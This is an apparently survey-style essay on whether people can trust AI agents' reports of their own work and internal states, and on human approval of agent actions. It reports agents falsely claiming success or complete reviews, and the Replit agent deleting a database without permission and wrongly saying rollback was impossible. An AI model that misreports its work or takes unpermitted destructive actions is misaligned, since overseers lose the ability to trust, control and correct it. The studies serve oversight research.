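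Some of the missing facts were important. Two models separately judged which of 200 questions would matter to a supervisor's decisions, and the difference was 36.1 points on the questions both considered relevant. No supervisors took part, so this is only a rough guide to what a person would need. Often the report mentioned the fact, but too vaguely to be useful. Two human annotators attributed 55 and 59 per cent of the missing information in a sample to these vague mentions, and a smaller share to facts that never appeared. Adding a bare mention to the report did not help readers answer the questions, but adding the evidence raised scores by about 19 points.

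A person can therefore recover something an agent left out by asking the right question, as long as the agent answers truthfully. If it answers falsely, asking only produces another false report. In the usual approval prompt, the agent asks the question and decides what to mention, so the person gets the kind of report that scored 52 per cent. They could get closer to 94 per cent by questioning the agent before they confirm, but only if they knew what to ask, and someone who has never heard of the second device is unlikely to ask what happens on it.

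OverclaimBench gives a reason not to rely too much on the 93.6 per cent. Its prompts asked agents to report the scope of their review, yet the agents falsely claimed a complete review in more than half of the incomplete runs. The two results are compatible because OverclaimBench made one general request at the start of a long task, while Xu and colleagues asked specific questions afterwards about facts in the record. Neither study asked an agent that had just overclaimed whether it had opened a particular file, which is the question a careful person would most want to ask.

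The CTXGAP figures also depend heavily on one model, HY4-preview, which did the repairs, wrote the questions, answered them as the reader and did much of the grading. When DeepSeek extracted new facts from the same 37 repairs, wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers, the difference between the reports and the full record was 39.8 points, almost the same as the original 40.7. The repairs were not a random sample, and difficult ones were underrepresented.

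### Reports in everyday coding work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 435 work reports from a public collection of developers' own coding sessions, without planted defects or prepared questions. They compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went identifiably beyond what the record established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24 per cent of the reports, and three or more in 13.1 per cent. One researcher made the judgments and another verified them. They did not count claims they could not settle from the record as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher.

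Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents had corrected or admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3 per cent overstated success. The rest misdescribed an observation, credited work to the wrong place or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation, and some claims fell into more than one category. These proportions cover only errors that users noticed, and subtler ones may well follow a different pattern.

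Many of the overstated claims were based on real work. In one case, an agent tested a plugin's start-up against a simulated version of the program that would use it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. In another case, an agent reported that a new fix was deployed and healthy, but the health check it relied on had examined an older version of the software.

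This makes the person's part of the check harder than it sounds, because looking at the evidence helps only if they compare it with the specific claim. In either case, a developer who opened the log would have found a genuine pass. To catch the fault, they would also have had to ask what the test had covered, or which version the health check referred to.

Correcting a misreport took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time, although the median time was 5.6 minutes. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the record. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the faithful ones. The same model caught 60 per cent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers measured these rates against their own annotations, which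 may share some errors with the detector.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 20,574 coding sessions. It defines misalignment as a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to find 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58 per cent of them, or about 3,640, an agent misreported the status of its work. This frequently cited figure is a share of misalignment episodes, not of all sessions.

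It also leaves out every false report that a developer believed, or noticed and quietly fixed. The ones developers believed matter most for a confirmation check, because the person has in effect confirmed a false report. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their figure of 37.24 per cent because they inspected reports whether or not anyone had complained. But the two percentages have different denominators, so the difference between them does not measure how many false reports go unnoticed.

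Tang and colleagues found that misalignment became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of it. This growth was not statistically significant within either of the two settings they studied, code editors and command-line tools. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, and self-reporting problems made up a larger share of misalignment there (26.7 per cent, against 20.4 in code editors), which may account for part of the growth. The trend could also mean that agents are improving faster at coding than at reporting.

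Agents rarely correct themselves unprompted. Among misalignment episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself in 3 per cent and the developer had to object in 91 per cent.

### Claims of success checked against the world

Some studies compare an agent's report with the final state of the system it worked on, rather than with the record of what it did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, meaning the final state of the database did not match what the task required. Advani counted a false success when the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened.

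| Service | Failures with a false claim of success | Failures the agent acknowledged | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The middle column is another estimate of the hit rate, and it is much higher for telecom. In those conversations, the simulated customer could independently check facts such as whether a device worked. This may have prevented false claims, which would be encouraging for safety checks in which the person can see the system's state directly. However, telecom was the only service where the customer could do this, and Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more such settings.

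Advani also asked five language models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. None did much better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made them more likely to judge a task complete, whatever the outcome. People who read only an agent's summary see the same language, but Advani did not test whether it misleads them as much.

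Agents that act in a physical space can have even less evidence that their actions worked. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated houses on tasks such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agent received only a first-person view, with no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each episode with a report, which the researchers checked against the hidden state of the house. GPT-5.4's report was false in 54.0 per cent of its 1,000 episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4's was false in 69.9 per cent.

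Across the ten models analysed in detail, between 65 and 88 per cent of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had misjudged what it saw or had reported success to end the episode.

Some models reached the goal but did not report it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them, often because it kept moving around. A person waiting for its report would have had no reason to think the job was done.

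Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of episodes it both completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points.

These results don't apply well to coding agents, which can usually run a test or read an error message, but are more relevant to robots with limited sensors. An agent in OverclaimBench already had the evidence that contradicted its claim, so more careful reporting could help it. An agent in a simulated house might never have seen such evidence and may need another sensor.

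### The Replit database deletion

In the incident mentioned earlier, Replit's coding agent deleted the database of a customer, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported from his social media posts that when he questioned the agent in July 2025, it admitted running commands without permission. It said it did this because it panicked when its queries came back empty, but the record could confirm only that it had run the commands.

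The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the platform's rollback function would not work in this case. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that he had been told rollback was impossible because all versions of the database were gone, and then that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation had described the function as covering database changes.

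So in the same incident, the agent correctly answered a direct question about what it had done and wrongly answered another about whether the data could be restored. The first answer was in its record, like the facts behind Xu and colleagues' questions. The second depended on how Replit had built the platform, which the agent could not determine from the record of its own commands. A person questioning an agent has reason to give more weight to its answers about its own actions, and to look elsewhere for facts about the platform.

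Most of the false reports in these studies made things look better than they were, but this one made them look worse. It was still dangerous, because a customer who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. When an agent admits a serious fault, the rest of its account can sound more credible, but the admission and the claim about recovery needed separate checks. Lemkin could have checked that claim in the documentation, and he eventually disproved it by trying the rollback.

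## How well AI models detect trouble in themselves

Replit's coding agent attributed its deletion of the database to panic, and nobody could check that part of its account. The same problem arises with any report of an internal state. A language model may write "something may be distorting my answers" because something is distorting them, or because its training text contains many similar sentences. To tell which, researchers need to know the model's actual state independently of its report, and the most direct way is to cause that state themselves.

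### What counts as an introspective report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the cause works inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written.
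- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the fact about its own state before it puts that fact into words.

A model can give a plausible report about itself without examining its internal state. A model that says it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, is right, but only because training taught it that answer. A model that reports that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules may have inferred this by rereading its own odd replies.

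Lindsey illustrates the fourth condition with a model that researchers have stimulated so that it tends to output the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins with the usual "I am thinking about" and then outputs "love". The answer is correct and the stimulation caused it, but nothing in the model had registered the state beforehand. Lindsey's experiments test this condition only indirectly, by asking questions that need an extra step, such as whether the model detects anything unexpected.

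The third condition is stricter than a safety check needs. An agent that rereads its own transcript and concludes that it has gone wrong gives a useful warning, but it can do so only after the trouble appears in the transcript, where anyone else could also find it. Introspection would be more useful because it could catch a fault earlier, or catch one that never appears in the transcript.

### Concept injection

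Concept injection creates a known internal state in a model and tests whether the model reports it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations of several Claude models for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents dust. Lindsey then told each model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to one layer's activations while it answered. In control trials, Lindsey used the same prompt but added nothing.

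A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before mentioning the injected concept, named the concept correctly, and remained coherent. Another model scored the trials. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

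Weak injections mostly went undetected, and strong ones impaired the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the injected pattern affected the reply even though the model reported detecting nothing, as when one injected with "ocean" answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Such self-reports work only if the disturbance is strong enough to detect but too weak to impair the reporting, and a real fault might well fall outside that range.

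The 20 per cent figure also depended on a prompt that told the model what to look for. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42 per cent of 50 trials with an injection and in 20 per cent of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had identified the injected concept. The vaguer question is closer to what a user could ask, because users rarely know in advance what might have gone wrong.

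In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's own reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations that came before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So tampering with the activations as well as the text can suppress a warning that tampering with the text alone would have produced.

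In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a prompt with ten labelled positions and injected a concept at one position or at none. They took each model's answer to be the label, or "none", that it rated most likely as its first word, so they didn't need another model to judge free-form answers.

| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Named a position when there was no injection |
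|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the models clearly had some access to the change. The accuracy figures are favourable because Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for accuracy and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best. The false alarms are more worrying. In trials where its internal state had not been altered, Llama wrongly named a position 3 per cent of the time when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, and 87 per cent of the time when they were digits in shuffled order. Only the way of answering differed between the two cases.

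Zou and colleagues also traced the report to two groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads help select the position. When they reset the gate heads to their undisturbed values, the models reported fewer positions, even though the router heads still carried information about where the injection was. A model can therefore answer "none" even when another part of its network contains the relevant information.

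Training can make these reports much better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who lightly fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and no false alarms, and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts that were not in the training set. Models trained this way would be excellent at flagging this one kind of fault, but it is much less certain that they would flag other kinds.

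### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

A model might reasonably have no habit of mentioning harmless concepts such as dust or bread. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, instead used a "pain" pattern that earlier researchers had found in the activations of open models. They had found that the pattern distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states, and that adding it made fine-tuned models choose destructive actions. Ferrara tested whether a model under the pattern's influence would report it, which did not require settling whether a model can feel pain.

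Each of Ferrara's models did a neutral task with the pattern added to its activations. In a new turn, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed and offered the answers pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing. Since the pattern also altered what the model wrote during the task, it could have answered correctly just by rereading that text. So Ferrara asked again with the same altered text but without the pattern. Only the difference between the two answers could count as evidence of introspection.

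Ferrara found that injecting the pattern for an emotion into a model made almost no difference to whether the model named that emotion. He tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, one of them in two versions, in 108 combinations of emotion, wording and strength. In 106 of these, the model never named the right emotion with the pattern present if it had failed to name it from the text alone. In each of the other two, it did so in one trial out of 120. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active during the question made little difference. At about the strength used in earlier research, the models named pain at most 1.9 per cent of the time.

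Yet the pattern strongly affected what the models did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 per cent of trials under the pain pattern and 29 per cent under the sadness pattern. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, also distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy at the point where the model gave its report.

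Ferrara then trained a small add-on that taught the models to report the state, and they did so correctly on all 40 new tasks. So the models could report the state but did not do so by default. The skill hardly transferred to states outside the training, and the trained Llama model reported most of those as nothing.

A model without the injection was better at recognising pain in the answers than the affected model was. At the highest injection strength, it read the answers as if someone else had written them and recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on which model had produced them. This gives a person deciding whether an agent is fit to continue a reason to read its recent writing before asking it how it is.

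Ferrara and Lindsey tested different kinds of models, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Lindsey's best performers were among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, while Ferrara tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Ferrara's result therefore does not show that a leading commercial model would also fail to report its state. Ferrara did include a prompt modelled on the concept-injection studies, but it made little difference. The results still show that a state can change a model's actions without appearing in its self-report.

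### Ratings on a scale

A simpler approach is to ask the model for a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this with eight open models in 100 ten-turn conversations each. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and compared the rating with a probe for the same state. They read the probe during the reply before the question and again as the model began its answer.

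The ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. Where the ratings and the probed state were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in ratings when read after the question and 2.0 per cent when read before it. The question shifted the probed state by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the shift seems to come from the change of subject rather than the mention of feelings.

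Of the four states the models rated, focus is the closest to fitness for work. Over the ten turns, the probe for focus fell on average while the models' ratings of their own focus rose. The ratings also often failed to distinguish one state from another. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Larger models did no better on either problem, across sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

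A probe is an imperfect measure, although Martorell and Bianchi checked theirs by steering the models and having another model judge the resulting text. Their results apply to moods in small chatbots, and results might differ for a large agent rating its own reliability. But stopping an agent to ask how it is doing also changes the subject, and the agent may describe the state that the question produced.

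### Training models to report checkable facts

One way around the problem is to train models on internal facts that a computer can verify. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, compares this to proprioception, people's sense of where their limbs are. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert in layer 17 the router had ranked highest for the word "cat". The text does not contain the answer, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would almost always be wrong.

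Training changes the network, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be true. Geiping therefore derived each correct answer from the model's state at that point in training. With answers recorded earlier, the model could only have improved by guessing from the surrounding words instead of detecting its own state.

The models learned to report their routing and their most likely alternative to a given word, among other things, and kept their general abilities. They did not learn to report the top expert's share of the routing weight. When two experts were so nearly tied that rounding decided between them, the models named one of the two but could only guess which had been chosen. Geiping also altered the routing artificially, which is more like a fault. The models reported the altered routing more accurately than chance, except when a random expert had replaced the router's first choice.

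So a model can learn to report some facts about its own processing that nobody could infer from its text, but they aren't the facts a user needs. Knowing which expert handled "cat" doesn't help anyone decide whether to halt, and even a report of how uncertain the model was about its next word doesn't show whether its repair to a billing system will work. Models that got better at reporting their routing also didn't become noticeably more honest or truthful in other ways.

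### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is more useful because people can eventually check it against the outcome. A system is calibrated if it succeeds in about 80 per cent of the cases where it states 80 per cent confidence, and likewise for other values. Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bands by stated confidence, measure the gap in each band between average confidence and the actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band.

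Calibration alone does not make a good stop signal. An agent that succeeds in 35 per cent of its tasks and reports 35 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help identify which tasks to stop. Identifying them requires discrimination, which the studies below measure with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

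Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate the chance of success on 100 difficult software tasks. They collected estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after the code change was finished. The same model did the work and gave the estimates, but the estimates usually came from a separate copy that could read the code but not run it.

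| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average confidence after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident, estimating its chance of success at 99 per cent on average before it started. Across the models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 per cent or more. For the ordinary review of finished work, the share was 72 per cent. Such high overconfidence is a problem at this stage because this is when an agent reports finished work and asks for approval. In an earlier study that Kaddour and colleagues cite, Barkan and colleagues (2025) also found overconfidence in every model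 they tested, before and during coding tasks.

Seeing the finished work seems to have made the models more easily convinced that it was correct. One task required a browser to support a new dark-mode setting. Before the work, the model gave a 45 per cent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk as getting the name of an internal setting wrong. After seeing a tidy-looking solution, it gave 82 per cent, but the solution failed. The differences in AUROC between the two stages are too small to be statistically reliable with 100 tasks, but they are in the same direction for all three models.

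Confidence fell during the work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average dropped from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. It dropped further on tasks that succeeded (46 points on average) than on tasks that failed (38 points). A rule that halted the agent whenever its confidence fell below some level would have stopped many tasks that in fact succeeded.

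Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. With this instruction, 45 per cent of failed tasks received at least 70 per cent confidence, down from 72 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell about equally for good and bad work, so the instruction did not make that model any better at finding failures.

Training can improve discrimination too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. In one version, the reward for a stated confidence c was

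1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. A model that states 0.9 and then fails gets 0.19, whereas one that states 0.3 and fails gets 0.91. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. The model therefore gains nothing on average by exaggerating in either direction.

Before training, the AUROC was close to chance in all three of Hathidara's test environments (two sets of text-based games and a simulated shop). Training on recorded attempts raised it to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of this improvement came from simple cues. A formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained model in both sets of games, though not in the shop.

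The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could tell this from the first step. It was much less able to distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task. For the check on reported states, the first skill could keep an agent from taking on a job it can't do, but the agent would need the second to stop partway through a job it can usually do when something has gone wrong.

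### Agents that stop to ask

Deployed agents sometimes stop on their own to ask for clarification. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed about half a million sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports on its blog that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

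The reasons for stopping matter more than the rate. In a sample of completed turns, a Claude model sorted the agent's stops by cause:

- to offer a choice between approaches, 35 per cent
- to gather diagnostic information or test results, 21 per cent
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 13 per cent
- to ask for missing passwords or access, 12 per cent
- to get approval or confirmation before acting, 11 per cent

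None of the reasons on this list is that the agent itself might be faulty. The list covers only common reasons, so the agent may sometimes have reported faults in itself, but most of the stops were about the task or the user's wishes. Anthropic interprets the increase in stops on more complex tasks as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Usage data can't show whether it is, because nobody recorded when the agent should have stopped.

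Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in which the right moments to ask for help are known. They removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". The agent could ask for the missing information at any time, and a language model standing in for a human answered if the question was specific enough. Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

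| Model | Database tasks: gaps found | Database tasks: questions on target | Software tasks: gaps found | Software tasks: questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

A model's hit rate for missing information is the share of gaps it finds. On software tasks, no model found even half of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent had to fill every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information at the start, but 39 per cent when it had to decide for itself what to ask.

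Their successors still have trouble knowing what to ask. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on computer tasks for simulated users who often left out requirements. Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had omitted. Some of the others may have been reasonable, such as a request to confirm a price. But forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to make up for the missing requirements.

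The way developers score agents may also discourage them from stopping. In 11.2 per cent of the cases where an agent lost points in Li and colleagues' tests, the automatic checker had marked it down for stopping as the user wanted. In one case, a simulated older user hiring a freelancer asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer and received the top rating from the user, but no credit for completing the task. Developers who train agents with checkers like this one will teach them to carry on when the user wants them to stop.

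### How much a warning or an all-clear reveals

Lindsey's two questions give a rough idea of how much a person can learn from a self-report. When the prompt explained the possible injection, the model detected about 20 per cent of injections and raised no false alarms in 100 trials, a result compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. If someone had tampered with the model's activations in 10 per cent of sessions, then even at a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, a warning would raise the chance of tampering from 10 to 43 per cent, while an all-clear would lower it only to about 8 per cent.

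If asked the general question about anything unusual, the model would answer yes in 42 per cent of the altered sessions and 20 per cent of the normal ones. A yes would then raise the chance of tampering from 10 to 19 per cent, and a no would lower it to about 7 per cent. False alarms remove most of the value of a yes, and a no is still weak evidence because the model misses more than half of the altered sessions. For models like Ferrara's, which almost never report the injected state, a no would leave the chance at 10 per cent.

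These numbers come from artificial injections into one model, and other faults could be easier or harder to detect. Still, a person has good reason to investigate a warning, particularly from a system that seldom gives one, and much less reason to feel reassured when there is no warning. The same is true of agents that ask for missing information. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14 per cent of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, so a user who saw it finish a task without asking a question would have learned almost nothing about whether it had the information it needed.

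## People who approve without checking

An agent's self-report misses so many faults that the check depends on a person looking at the evidence before answering, and many people don't look. Some have stopped paying attention because the prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless (habituation). Others accept the machine's report instead of checking it themselves (automation bias). Both lead to the same approval, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

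### Habit and trust

Habituation comes from repetition, so someone who has approved forty harmless commands may approve the forty-first without reading it. If this is the main problem, people should catch more faults early in a session than late, and more when prompts are rare. The wording of a prompt should matter little, because hardly anyone would read it. Trust in the agent should also matter little, because people can click through requests even from an agent they distrust.

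Automation bias comes from trust in the machine, so it can affect the first report a person sees. The person may read every word and still accept a false claim. If automation bias is the main problem, people should accept more errors from a machine whose reports sound confident or have usually been right, and fewer from one they have just seen fail. Asking for confirmation less often would then make little difference.

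*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software for security flaws, summarises earlier research that divides automation bias errors into two kinds. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Users can make both kinds when they read an agent's report of its work. A user who believes Claude Sonnet 5's claim to have read all 240 proofs makes an error of commission, while one who doesn't notice that GPT-5.6-terra left 85 files out of its report makes an error of omission.

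Habit and trust are hard to separate, because a long run of correct reports both reduces attention and builds trust. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explains over-reliance on automation by how people allocate their attention, which makes the two even harder to separate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could then treat an approval given out of fatigue as a preference.

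### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of how people respond to an agent's permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered.

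Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval never ran anything dangerous. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks each command before it runs, and auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent).

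| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers are calculated from the totals. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Letting either check stop a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 per cent with auto mode alone to 89.6 per cent. The testers approved 85 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked as dangerous, so they were missing more than just the subtle cases.

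Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation during a session would produce this decline, but it can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit from other work, trusted the agent, or had no particular reason to care. The decline could also have arisen because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 may have included more careless testers from the start. Anthropic reports no analysis that would separate this from the effect of seeing many prompts.

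The decline would reduce the share of true warnings that a person can override before doing more harm than good. If a self-report catches half of all faults, that limit equals the person's chance of stopping a fault that the report missed. Assuming the testers' results carry over to reported states, the limit would fall from about one true warning in six early in a session to one in twenty later.

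### How much weight the test can bear

Anthropic compared people with its own product and published the result in its announcement of the product change that the result supports. It also promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. This does not make the counts wrong, but an outside replication would be very useful.

The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be at work, because they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment also does not establish why testers approved the command. Anthropic does not report how many of them would have recognised it as dangerous if asked to examine it, so some of the 910 approvals may have come from people who read the command but did not understand it. It also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, even though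 a person who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

The study's prompts were also about commands rather than the agent's condition. Someone who reads a command can tell whether it deletes a database or lists files, but a false report that the tests passed looks exactly like a true one. This suggests that people would catch even fewer false all-clears than dangerous commands unless they opened the log. Because no prompt in the study carried a warning, the result doesn't show how often people override a system that reports trouble.

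Anthropic also studied real use, where people had something to lose. From May to June 2026, it took sessions flagged by its safety systems, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a production database counted as 7. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the work. It still suggests that serious harm gets past people approving commands on their own projects.

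Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, is more cautious about the comparison. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The account concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, which the typical reviewers in the experiment evidently did not do. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

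### Approval rates

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the August announcement, up from 93 per cent in the March account. This figure can't by itself prove careless clicking, though it is often taken as proof. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic notes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The high rate is worrying because people in the experiment went on approving when the command was dangerous.

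The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. General deference to the agent can't easily explain both numbers, since people who trusted it blindly would accept its plans too. Habituation could help explain the difference, because plans come up less often than command prompts. Plans also describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and they concern the user's own wishes, which the user knows best. A rejection may mean only that the user wanted something changed, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch faults.

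An agent's report on its own condition, such as "All the tests passed", is as easy to read as a plan, but it can arrive as often as a command prompt, and the user has no special knowledge of whether it is true. The 39 per cent figure is therefore a poor reason to expect people to scrutinise such reports.

Many users turn off permission prompts for some or all actions. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands (text commands to the computer's operating system). In nearly all these cases, the rule was broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports one possible reason from a small user study. Of the 16 participants, 3 said they read permission prompts carefully,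 and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them.

### Prompts that reveal too little

Approval can also fail when people do more than click through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of these, someone suffered actual harm, such as lost documents or a wiped drive. The rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated, or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

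Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. As a result, the user in most of the 105 cases never saw the relevant prompt. In 31 cases, the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide. Six cases fall into both groups.

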